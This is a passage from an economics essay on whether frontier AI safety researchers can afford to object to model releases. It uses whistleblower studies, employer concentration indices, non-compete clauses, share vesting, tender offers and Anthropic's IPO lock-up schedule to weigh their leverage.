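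Dey and colleagues also searched public records on whistleblowers, and their best-known result is a lasting fall in income of 7.3 to 8.6%, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. That estimate comes from 86 whistleblowers, each matched with a colleague who had held a similar job at the same company and had not sued, though people often attach it to the full search, which covered up to 1,168 whistleblowers. The records did not include salaries, so Dey and colleagues used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. Someone who lost half their pay but stayed in the same house would show no loss. The whistleblowers may also have differed from their matched colleagues in personality, since people who sue their employers may be unusual in that respect, and some of the colleagues may never have known about the fraud.

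Dey and colleagues compare this loss with an expected reward of about $140,000, which they calculated by multiplying the chance of a settlement (18.5%) by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and the whistleblower's share (20%). Lost income of $6,500 a year would take more than 20 years to reach that sum. But most people who sue receive nothing, and those who are paid wait four years on average.

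The reward does seem to influence people's decisions. When appeals courts made rulings that increased what whistleblowers could expect to receive, the number of suits in the affected districts rose by 6.9%, and a larger share of suits ended in settlement. Employees were no less likely to raise the problem inside the company first. So money can encourage people to speak as well as keep them silent, a possibility that bears on company shares as well. (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal studied the role of employees' stock options in exposing misreporting.)

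Senior managers may be the closest match to highly paid researchers, but the networking profiles included only six. None moved to a job as good as the one they had left, and half became self-employed. Yet five years after suing, the senior managers in the matched sample were living in richer neighbourhoods than before, compared with their former colleagues. Both results come from too few people to be much of a guide to what an AI researcher should expect.

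### Comparing complaints with concentration directly

None of these studies compared complaint rates in markets with few and many employers, which would most directly test the claim about AI researchers. In Equitable Growth's *Underreporting of workplace sexual harassment increases amid worse U.S. labor market conditions*, the economist Kate Bahn writes that workers may fear retaliation more when they have few alternative employers or when unemployment is high. But Dahl and Knepper, whose study she was discussing, tested only unemployment and benefits. Gehlbach's work on Russian wage delays is a little closer to the AI case, but he was explaining why workers didn't strike, which is a different question from why a person doesn't report something.

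Unemployment is a poor proxy for concentration. Both reduce the number of places that might offer someone a job, but they can have opposite effects on how much the employer fears losing that person. In a recession, a worker who loses a job competes with many others for each vacancy and is easy to replace. Dahl and Knepper point out that this could make employers quicker to retaliate. A researcher at a frontier lab has few possible employers, but each of them may be desperate to hire, and the current employer may struggle to find a replacement.

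Economists could test this more directly by comparing the EEOC's records, which show the industry and location of each charge, with the Herfindahl index for the same industries and places. The main difficulty would be that large employers are more likely than small ones to have a personnel department, a complaints procedure or a union, and any of these could change the number of complaints that reach a regulator.

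### How far the results carry over to AI researchers

The most obvious difference is wealth. In North Carolina, the maximum benefit fell by $7,000, which could cover months of rent for a restaurant or shop worker. A researcher with a million dollars in the bank would hardly notice the loss. If benefits affect complaints because people fear they can't pay their bills, they should have almost no effect on that researcher.

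It might not be zero if people also care about how much they give up. A researcher paid $1 million a year who spent a year out of work, roughly what the False Claims Act whistleblowers went through, would lose about $1 million in salary, plus any shares that would have vested. The researcher could live comfortably through that year and still think this was a great deal to give up for one objection. These studies don't show whether the amount lost or the hardship it causes matters more to people, because for most of the workers in them a large loss was also a hardship.

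Leaving the industry could also affect AI researchers differently from other whistleblowers. Among the 89 whistleblowers, 35% changed industry for their next job, and 42% had done so by their latest one. Some would have moved anyway, but changing industry is also a way to escape a bad reputation among former employers. An accountant can take the same skills from a hospital to a manufacturer. If a handful of frontier labs all thought of a safety researcher as a troublemaker, the researcher could still find well-paid work, but probably without access to the most advanced models. Someone who took the job to make those models safer might mind that more than a pay cut. But a lab that wants to look responsible might be glad to hire a researcher who had criticised its rival.

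The legal difference is probably more important than either of these. The workers in these studies could complain to someone with power over their employer. The EEOC can investigate harassment, a safety regulator can penalise a factory, and a court can make a company repay the government. A worker with a valid complaint doesn't need their own leverage, because the agency or court supplies it. The worker only has to come forward, and a better fallback makes that easier.

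A researcher who thinks a lab is about to release a model too early may be objecting to something legal. In that case, no agency can order the lab to wait, and there is no settlement for the researcher to share in. The researcher can only try to persuade the lab, threaten to leave, or hope that publicity changes its plans. A better fallback may well make researchers readier to object, as it seems to do for other workers, but labs won't necessarily change their plans more often. The increases in violations and penalties that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found depended on a regulator that could act on workers' reports.

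Disputes about lawful conduct are also harder to study. Dahl and Knepper could use the EEOC's decisions to sort strong complaints from weak ones, but when a researcher argues that a model needs another month of tests, there is often no agreed standard for deciding whether the researcher was right. If the lab releases the model and nothing goes wrong, the warning may have been mistaken or the lab may have been lucky. A count of safety objections at AI companies would therefore mix serious warnings with ordinary disagreements about risk.

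## How many employers frontier and safety researchers can choose from

How many employers an AI researcher can choose from depends on which jobs they would accept. Someone who insists on training the most capable models has perhaps ten possible employers, while someone who would also test released models, advise a government or teach has far more. Other labour markets can also be hard to define. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, notes that the boundaries between occupations, industries and places can be blurry.

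### How the market's boundary changes the answer

Competition authorities usually calculate the Herfindahl index with shares in percent and call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Five equal employers then score 2,000 instead of 0.2, and the maximum is 10,000.

Suppose, using invented shares, that four labs have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the jobs. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If researchers would also work for any of twenty other employers, each with 2% of the jobs in this wider market, the four labs split the remaining 60% in the same proportions as before, which gives them 24, 18, 12 and 6%. The squares of their shares add up to 1,080 and the twenty small employers add 80, so the index falls to 1,160.

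US merger guidelines provide thresholds for judging concentration. Under the 2023 version, the authorities presume a merger illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The 2010 version set these levels at 2,500 and 200. In February 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said the agency would keep the 2023 guidelines, according to GRIP's *FTC and DOJ sticks with 2023 merger guidelines*.

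In the example, the index is far above 1,800 in the narrow market and well below it in the wide one, although the labs employ the same people in both. If the two smallest labs merged, the index would rise by 400 in the narrow market, and the authorities would presume the merger illegal. In the wide market, the index would rise by 144 to 1,304, so they would not presume it illegal. The threshold is only a guide for judging mergers, so an index above it does not prove that employers have power over their workers.

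Competition economists often decide which employers belong in a market by imagining that a group of them all cut pay by about 5%. If so many workers would leave for jobs outside the group that the cut would be unprofitable, the group is too narrow. For leverage over safety, a better test would be to imagine that every frontier lab began to ignore safety objections. Some researchers would move to a university or a start-up, so their market includes those employers. Others would stay because only the labs have the models they want to study, so their market includes only the labs.

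### Researchers who build models

Good figures on lab staff are scarce. Palazzolo's organisation chart, *Anthropic*, put the company's total staff at around 3,000 in May 2026. But Epoch AI, a research group, warns that companies' headcounts appear sporadically and that a newly reported figure may be months old.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the broadest recent count of researchers, by the British data company Zeki Data. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Ten employers of equal size would have a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of 1,000, so the index for these ten must be higher if they differ in size. Including their smaller competitors would lower it.

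Data on moves are better evidence of researchers' choices. The first two columns of figures below come from Zeki. The last column comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, and covers people hired over the previous two years.

| Company | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Hires per departure | Recent hires who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) | 80% |
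| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

The number of hires per departure partly reflects growth. If two labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100, the one that hires 1,100 has a ratio of 11 and the one that hires 200 has a ratio of 2. The fall in DeepMind's ratio from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 is still striking, because the company was growing throughout.

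Many of the people who leave one lab join another. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If the index is calculated from these destinations instead of from jobs, it is at least 1,262, however the other 40% are divided. It is at most about 1,800 if no other employer hired more of them than OpenAI did. People leaving DeepMind therefore had a real choice of employers, but three companies hired most of them.

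Zeki's data also show how quickly such a market can become less concentrated. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. That share alone adds 2,401 to the index, which put hiring in the region above the American threshold regardless of the other employers' shares. By 2025–26 DeepMind's share was 18.6%, which adds only 346. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI gained most from the decline. Researchers who build models in London probably have better alternatives to their current employer now than three years ago, so if concentration reduces researchers' leverage, DeepMind's London staff should have gained some.

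Few of the reported reasons for leaving DeepMind concerned safety. Current and former staff told Nolan about cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Zeki's founder also pointed to DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing research. This comes closer to a safety complaint, because the *Financial Times* had reported in 2025 that the rules made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products. The departures coincided with the new rules, but that does not prove the rules caused them.

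### Jobs for safety researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts 604 full-time jobs in technical AI safety at 67 active organisations. Only 90 are at frontier labs: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. xAI is not listed. Two British government bodies have 51 jobs, including 50 at the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. University groups have about 130, and non-profits and smaller companies have the remaining 330 or so. A separate list of policy and other non-technical work has about 490 jobs, only 20 of them at OpenAI and DeepMind.

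The count almost certainly understates the number of safety researchers at the labs. Its compiler estimated team sizes from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and calls the final figures intuitive guesses. One reader replied that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and the compiler accepted that the lab figures might be too low. The list also leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time.

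The index shows how much this matters:

| Safety jobs included | Index |
|---|---|
| The four labs only | 3,395 |
| All 604 jobs | 324 |
| All jobs, with five times as many at the labs | About 840 |
| All jobs, with ten times as many at the labs | About 1,420 |

Even if the labs employed ten times as many safety researchers as are listed, the whole field would still have fewer than 1,800. Safety researchers as a group depend on a handful of employers only if they want to work inside a frontier lab.

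The jobs on the list are not necessarily vacant, and a typical organisation has only about five people. But some outside employers badly want to hire. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering up to $503,000 a year. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, summarises a Business Insider interview in which METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that it could raise the money to grow many times over and that its real constraint was a shortage of people. A well-regarded safety researcher who lost a lab job would probably find another job quickly.

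University jobs may be a less secure fallback. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that AI labs are drawing professors and students away from universities. If the head of a research group leaves for a lab, the group may have no jobs to offer.

### What safety researchers give up outside

The biggest loss for a safety researcher who leaves a lab is probably access to models before release. Safety researchers inside a lab may be able to examine a model during training and suggest changes before anyone uses it. Outsiders need the lab's permission. Leaving need not end all access, because METR works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to evaluate their latest models, though the labs decide how much METR sees.

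Models that anyone can download let researchers do some safety research without working at a frontier lab. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes how Meta released its Llama models for others to run and modify on their own computers. A university researcher can study the internals of such a model without asking a lab. However, this work may miss dangers that appear only in more capable models that labs keep to themselves.

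Researchers also lose computing power. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, puts the cost of training a single model at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Few non-profits could repeat such a run to test whether a different training method would have made the model safer. The loss matters much less to researchers who work on theory or test models through the same interface as paying customers.

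The pay gap can be large too. The Brookings essay reports packages of $5 million or more a year for standout researchers, about ten times METR's top salary. That comparison overstates the pay cut most safety researchers would take, since few earn as much as the standouts. Someone who chose safety work out of concern for the public may also accept a pay cut more readily than a loss of access.

In his letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create modern AI, urged safety-minded researchers to leave the labs. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. Researchers he persuades no longer see a job outside the labs as second best. This makes their threat to leave more credible, but a lab may be unable to keep them by addressing their concerns about a single model.

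### Why labs may be unable to afford departures

The Brookings essay makes nearly the opposite argument to the one about concentration. It holds that AI staff may be "the most powerful workforce in modern history" because so few people can do the work. It cites an AI technologist who once estimated that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but the essay argues that labs still cannot replace their best people quickly, because a suitable doctorate takes years to earn. It adds that losing staff could be fatal to an AI lab, whereas thousands of people could do most jobs at an ordinary technology company.

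Frontier AI companies compete for each other's researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman runs a rival company, but OODA Loop also reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Google had already paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind most language models, with part of the team at his start-up, Character.ai. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that he left for OpenAI in June 2026.

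Axios notes that one major departure from a lab can set off others. Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. A manager who refuses a star's request therefore has to consider the whole team. In the earlier calculation, a 40% chance of losing someone worth $5 million has an expected cost of $2 million. If three equally valuable colleagues would follow, the expected cost is $8 million.

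Researchers can also start their own companies, which factory workers in a company town could seldom do. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three prominent colleagues to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, raised $1.1 billion in the first funding round of his London company, Ineffable Intelligence. New companies can also reach the frontier quickly. Korinek and Vipra point out that xAI had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months of its founding.

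The most important example is Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 after disagreements over OpenAI's approach to safety. By June 2026 its private valuation was $965 billion, according to the investment firm inter.capital. If a lab ignores its researchers' objections, they may therefore leave and compete with it.

The Brookings essay adds that AI staff already use their power, for example by opposing military contracts and pressing executives to create oversight bodies. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion within their companies. Both accounts are evidence against the idea that a small number of employers can keep their AI staff quiet.

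### What high pay leaves unsettled

The bidding does show that star researchers have excellent outside options. But as the markdown formula implies, even very high pay can coexist with monopsony power. If a researcher's ideas cut the cost of a $1 billion training run by 5%, they save the lab $50 million, and a $5 million package is a tenth of that. (The 5% is invented, and the sum gives one person credit that colleagues and computers would share.)

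The reported bidding was also mostly for people who build models or lead large research projects. They have the most leverage over a release, but they may not be the ones who find the danger. A safety researcher who finds it might still benefit if a valued model builder takes up the concern. Otherwise, the lab may think it can manage without the safety researcher, however much it would pay to keep Shazeer or Jumper.

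Large offers do not always persuade people to leave. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to match Meta's highest offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers who had not received one. He said that his staff were staying anyway. This is monopsony power in the economic sense, since Anthropic could pay less than a rival and keep its workers. But the same loyalty could give those workers leverage over safety. According to Axios, top researchers weigh responsible leadership when they choose a lab, along with pay, computing power and the company's prospects. If people turned down more money because they trusted Anthropic to be careful, the company would risk losing them by becoming careless.

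How much leverage researchers gain from having several possible employers depends on whether another lab would be more careful. Korinek and Vipra found that, as of September 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and Meta had each released or updated their top model within the previous three months. OpenAI's latest update came within a week of DeepMind taking first place in a widely used ranking. A researcher who thought such releases left too little time for testing might have had the same complaint at all five companies. Competition for customers can therefore reduce researchers' leverage over safety, even as competition for staff raises their pay.

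New start-ups do not always remain independent. Korinek and Vipra describe deals in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and much of its staff while paying to license its technology. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in 2024 for $650 million, and Amazon made a similar deal with Adept. A researcher who leaves a large company for a start-up could therefore end up back at a large company.

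The Brookings essay acknowledges that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone. Executives control the budgets, and when someone resigns over the company's direction, others take their place, often with similar ideas. The essay's claim is strongest for staff who act together.

### Non-compete clauses

A researcher whom several employers want to hire may still be unable to join any of them soon. A non-compete clause bars someone from working for a competitor for some time after they leave. Google DeepMind has used these clauses in Britain. TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing* reports that they often last six months for people working on high-profile projects such as Gemini, Google's main AI model, and may last a year for senior researchers. Some spend the time on "garden leave", when they receive full pay but can't work elsewhere. Google said that it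 used the clauses selectively and that its contracts were in line with market standards.

Full pay during garden leave removes much of the financial risk of leaving. But one former DeepMind employee asked who would want to hire someone who could not start for a year, which is a long time in AI. People on garden leave also usually remain employees, so they may have to wait longer to speak freely.

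The delay also helps the lab, since the researcher's knowledge is less useful to a rival a year later. Suppose a researcher asks for an extra week of testing that would cost the lab $1 million. If a non-compete cuts the chance of the researcher leaving over a refusal from 40% to 20%, and the cost of losing them from $5 million to $3 million, the expected cost of refusing falls from $2 million to $600,000. The lab then no longer has a financial reason to agree to the testing.

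British law on non-competes may change. Global Workplace Insider (2025) describes a government consultation, open until February 2026, with options ranging from banning all non-competes to banning them only for employees earning below a threshold, possibly £125,140. Many senior AI researchers earn more than that and would gain nothing from the threshold alone. In its response, the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, supported a ban below a threshold and a legal limit on the length of clauses above it. The limit would probably matter more than the ban to a DeepMind researcher.

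California courts do not enforce non-competes in employment contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters there, so many researchers can resign from one lab and start at another without waiting. Two people doing similar work for the same company in London and California could have quite different outside options, which is one reason to be careful about treating frontier AI as a single labour market.

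### Lawsuits and shared investors

California's ban does not allow departing staff to take trade secrets. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code, when they changed jobs. A federal judge dismissed an earlier version of the suit in February 2026 and ended the case in June. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation during his recruitment.

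A month later Apple sued OpenAI and former Apple employees (Deutscher, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI, former employees over alleged intellectual property theft*). Apple later said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). These are allegations, and neither case was about safety. But a suit that names employees can frighten people who have taken nothing, because they may have to pay for a defence. It could also make a new employer more cautious about hiring a researcher whose old lab is angry with them.

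Some rival labs are also linked by investment. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, holds about 14% of Anthropic and has pledged to invest up to $40 billion in it, according to Parameter, a financial news site. Anthropic has agreed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services over five years. Amazon, which develops its own models, is another large investor in Anthropic.

Such a stake slightly reduces what Alphabet loses when a DeepMind researcher moves to Anthropic. If the researcher adds $10 million to Anthropic's value, Alphabet's share of the gain is $1.4 million, which is too little to make it indifferent to losing people. A shared investor could also discourage rivals from recruiting each other's staff, which several Silicon Valley firms once secretly agreed not to do, but staff moves show no sign of this. Fortune (2025) reported, using SignalFire data, that engineers were almost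 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as to go the other way.

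## How vesting and illiquid shares raise the cost of leaving

A researcher with several job offers can still find it expensive to leave, because much of their pay may be in shares they don't yet own or can't yet sell. Raising a safety concern can also cost shareholding researchers money, even if they keep their jobs, because the warning may lower the share price.

### What a researcher forfeits by leaving

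Suppose a lab grants a researcher $6 million of shares that vest in equal monthly amounts over 48 months, with no cliff. Each month, the researcher gains ownership of shares worth $125,000. A researcher who leaves after 18 months keeps $2.25 million and forfeits $3.75 million. The grant is for a fixed number of shares, so if the price has doubled by then, the researcher keeps $4.5 million and forfeits $7.5 million.

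| Leaves after | Keeps | Forfeits | Forfeits if the share price has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $0.75 million | $5.25 million | $10.5 million |
| 18 months | $2.25 million | $3.75 million | $7.5 million |
| 36 months | $4.5 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |

These sums overstate the loss, because the researcher would have had to keep working to earn the forfeited shares, and a new employer would also pay for that time. If the share price hasn't moved and a rival offers an identical grant, someone who leaves after 18 months loses nothing. If the price has doubled, the researcher earns $250,000 of shares a month by staying, but would earn $125,000 a month from a rival's new $6 million grant. Moving would lose them $3.75 million over the remaining 30 months. An early employee of a fast-growing lab can therefore earn far more than any employer, including their own, would offer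 a new recruit for the same work.

Being fired costs the researcher as much as resigning. If objecting to a release carries a 30% chance of being fired, the $3.75 million gap adds $1.125 million to the expected loss from speaking up.

A rival that badly wants the researcher may replace the forfeited shares, but most employers outside the frontier labs have no shares of comparable value to offer. METR's top salary of $503,000 is about $42,000 a month, while the researcher in the example gives up $250,000 a month in shares plus a lab salary. Most technical safety jobs are outside the labs, but someone with a large unvested grant may feel able to afford a move only to another lab. Share pay can therefore make the market more concentrated for that researcher even if the number of employers stays the same.

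The amount at stake falls as shares vest, but the lab can raise it again by granting more. After 24 months, the researcher still has $3 million of the original grant left to vest, valued at the original share price, and a new $3 million grant would bring the total back to $6 million. Like the pay rise in the earlier example, a new grant rewards the researcher but also gives them more to lose.

### Why OpenAI dropped its vesting cliff

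A cliff makes dismissal especially expensive in the first months of a job. With a 12-month cliff, a researcher on the $6 million grant who was dismissed after 11 months would lose $1.375 million of shares that would have vested by then without the cliff. A researcher who noticed a problem in their tenth month would therefore have a good financial reason to wait until the thirteenth to raise it.

OpenAI used the industry's standard 12-month vesting cliff until April 2025, when it cut the period to six months. In December it told staff it was ending the cliff, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). Fidji Simo, the company's applications chief, told staff the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says*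 (2025). The *Journal* said OpenAI wanted them to do so without fearing that they would lose their jobs before receiving any shares.

That explanation relies on part of the theory about safety objections, that people are more cautious at work when they would lose shares if dismissed. Simo may well have been thinking of ambitious projects rather than arguments with managers, but a new researcher who wants to challenge a release gets the same protection as one who wants to try an unusual experiment.

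Nusca attributes the change to competition for staff, which he says has shifted power to sought-after employees for now. xAI had reportedly made a similar change that summer. OpenAI's change counts against a simple monopsony account. If researchers had nowhere else to go, OpenAI would have had little reason to weaken a rule that discouraged them from leaving, let alone twice in eight months. The change also gives researchers at other labs a better outside option, because they would now start earning shares immediately if they moved to OpenAI.

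But competition has also led labs to grant more shares. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reports that OpenAI's stock pay in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees and totaled about 46% of revenue. Google's average before it went public in the early 2000s was about a sixth as much per employee, adjusted for inflation. Fore thinks OpenAI pays this much to keep staff whom Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google are trying to recruit.

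A company-wide average is a poor guide to what a typical safety researcher receives. If competition raised a researcher's four-year grant from $2 million to $6 million, the amount they would forfeit by leaving after 18 months would rise from $1.25 million to $3.75 million. The competition that removed the cliff can therefore make a later departure more expensive, so a researcher who is better paid in every year may still be less willing to resign in the second.

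### Selling shares in a private company

OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so its staff have relied on tender offers to turn them into cash. In one such offer in December 2024, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*). About 400 current and former employees were eligible, and each could sell up to $10 million of vested stock. To qualify, they had to have received their restricted stock units (promises to deliver shares once certain conditions are met) more than two years earlier.

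Under those rules, the researcher in the example would not yet have been able to sell any shares after 18 months. They would have owned $2.25 million of shares, but if they had resigned to campaign for stronger safety testing, they would have needed other money to live on until a later sale.

Former employees could also sell shares to SoftBank, but current employees had priority if it was offered more than it would buy. Eligible current employees could sell the full $10 million, while OpenAI's rules assured former employees of only $2 million. Someone with $10 million of qualifying shares might therefore have had to wait to sell up to $8 million of them because they had left. This could have happened because the eligible stock was worth about $2 billion, $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to buy.

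According to Goldman, earlier offers made it harder for former employees to take part and penalised those who had joined competitors. After criticism, OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees could participate equally, although the rules in December still gave current staff priority.

A penalty for joining a competitor works somewhat like a non-compete clause. California's courts won't enforce one, but a company that controls the only practical way to sell its shares can still make it expensive to move to a rival. That control also leaves former staff dependent on the company's goodwill, even if the company never threatens to cancel their vested equity.

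People can also keep a financial interest in a lab long after leaving it. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, seemed to meet the criteria to sell any OpenAI shares they still held. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its employees were taking part in the sale.

### What changed when Anthropic listed

Some Anthropic employees had sold part of their shares privately to investors before the company went public, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The listing on 19 November 2026 created a public market for employees' remaining shares, but a lock-up prevented them from selling most of those shares immediately.

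Anthropic (2026) priced the offering at $83 a share and said existing stockholders would sell about 23.6 million of the 980 million shares. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares, which accounts for all 23.6 million, so ordinary staff sold none in the offering.

Other staff could start selling on the market that day. An amendment to the prospectus on 10 November limited these first sales to 10% of the group's locked-up securities, subject to other conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the schedule in the final prospectus:

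| Date | Shares that holders may begin to sell |
|---|---|
| First trading day | Up to 315 million, held by directors and officers other than the founders, and by current and former employees and consultants |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

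More shares become available after later earnings reports over the following year. The lock-up and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including investors' shares.

The first release treated former and current employees as one group, whereas OpenAI's 2024 tender offer had favoured current employees. Once the lock-up ends, a former Anthropic researcher won't need the company to arrange a sale or approve them as a seller. Google DeepMind and Meta staff are already in a similar position, because shares in Alphabet and Meta trade publicly. xAI's parent, SpaceX, also went public in 2026 with a staggered lock-up, which runs until mid-2027 according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

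Until then, Anthropic's staff have a financial reason to delay anything that might upset investors. A researcher who finds a problem in early December could sell more shares by waiting until February to speak publicly, but by then the model might already be in use.

Locked-up wealth can shrink quickly, as it did in Anthropic's first week of trading. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 on 24 November, according to Novaknown. Someone with 100,000 vested shares who sold 10% of them at the opening price would have received about $1.1 million before tax. Their other 90,000 shares would have lost about $2.7 million in value by 24 November. MarketWatch blamed the large supply of shares, not any safety concern, but the fall would still have hurt someone counting on those shares to pay for a career break.

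The listing did not end vesting. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that staff still had to meet a service condition for about 1.03 billion restricted stock units on 19 November. At $83 each, those units were worth about $85 billion, or roughly $16 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees. The holdings are almost certainly very unequal, so many people have far less than that at stake. But the total is so large that leaving Anthropic could still be very expensive for many researchers even after they can sell every vested share. (Anthropic is also giving employees a class of voting shares, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that these carry no economic rights, so losing them would cost a departing employee no money.)

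### When a warning would lower the share price

Being able to sell vested shares doesn't help researchers who still own them when they raise a concern. Suppose a researcher holds $10 million of shares and expects the price to fall by 10% if their warning changes the lab's decision. Changing the decision would then cost them $1 million. It was worth $3 million to them in the earlier example, so their net gain falls to $2 million. With a good fallback job and no threat to vested shares, the chance of success needed to justify speaking rises from 5% to 7.5%. With a poor fallback job, it rises from 30% to 45%.

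A rival's job offer doesn't solve this problem, because the rival probably won't compensate the researcher if the shares they keep lose value.

The researcher could avoid the loss by selling first, but that may be illegal. US law restricts insiders from trading on important information that the public doesn't have, and an undisclosed danger in a company's main product might well count. The Standard reports that Anthropic considered requiring ordinary employees to sell through preset trading plans. Under such a plan, an employee sets the terms of future sales before learning anything that would make trading improper. Those sales can continue after the employee discovers a problem, but they can't use the plan to sell everything just before going public with a warning.

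A safety warning won't always hurt shareholders. Investors might hardly notice a two-week delay to one model, and a serious accident could cost the company much more than the tests that would have prevented it. An employee who plans to hold shares for ten years may want the danger fixed for financial reasons as well as moral ones. An employee who expects to sell soon has less reason to care about an accident that might happen in two years.

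Evidence that shares keep people quiet comes mainly from research on accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studied stock options, which let employees buy shares at a fixed price and so become more valuable when the share price rises. Exaggerating profits usually raises a company's share price, so employees with options benefit from the exaggeration and would lose money if someone exposed it.

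The sample covered 784 shareholder actions involving 663 companies. While they were misreporting, the companies granted ordinary employees options averaging 2.49% of outstanding shares, compared with 1.62% at similar control companies. They also granted more in those years than in their own years without violations.

Call and colleagues then compared misreporting companies with and without whistleblowing allegations. Those without allegations had granted options averaging 2.44% of their shares, while those with allegations had granted 1.37%. (The 2.49% average in the comparison with control companies is higher than both figures, presumably because that comparison used a somewhat different sample.) Call and colleagues concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a financial reason to stay quiet.

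In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Richard Sloan (2016) called the evidence intriguing but largely circumstantial, and found it puzzling in several respects. He wanted further research to rule out other explanations and identify employees' motives.

Other explanations are possible. A young company that is short of cash may pay staff in options and also feel pressure to exaggerate its sales. If young companies also have fewer employees who understand the accounts, they might have fewer whistleblowers regardless of how they pay staff. The companies did not receive their option levels at random, so the study can't isolate the effect of options as cleanly as North Carolina's cut to unemployment benefits isolated the effect of a worse fallback. The study makes it plausible that options silence some employees, but it doesn't establish how many.

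The link to AI safety is even weaker. Exposing false accounts usually lowers a company's share price because investors learn that it earned less than they thought, but a warning about an AI model may not lower the price. However, a researcher who objects to a lawful release usually cannot expect a whistleblower reward to offset any loss on their shares.

### Whether wealth frees people to speak

Shares that have vested may have the opposite effect. A researcher who has sold $10 million of stock can hire a lawyer, live without a salary or take a low-paid job at a non-profit. Tender offers and stock-market listings would then increase researchers' leverage, because a threat to resign is more believable from someone who no longer needs the job.

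*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that the listing made nearly all of Anthropic's employees millionaires on paper, with up to 2,800 holding more than $10 million and 600 early employees more than $100 million. These figures come from a model and date from a day when the shares closed at $97.17. Even if they are much too high, many researchers will probably soon have enough cash to stop working.

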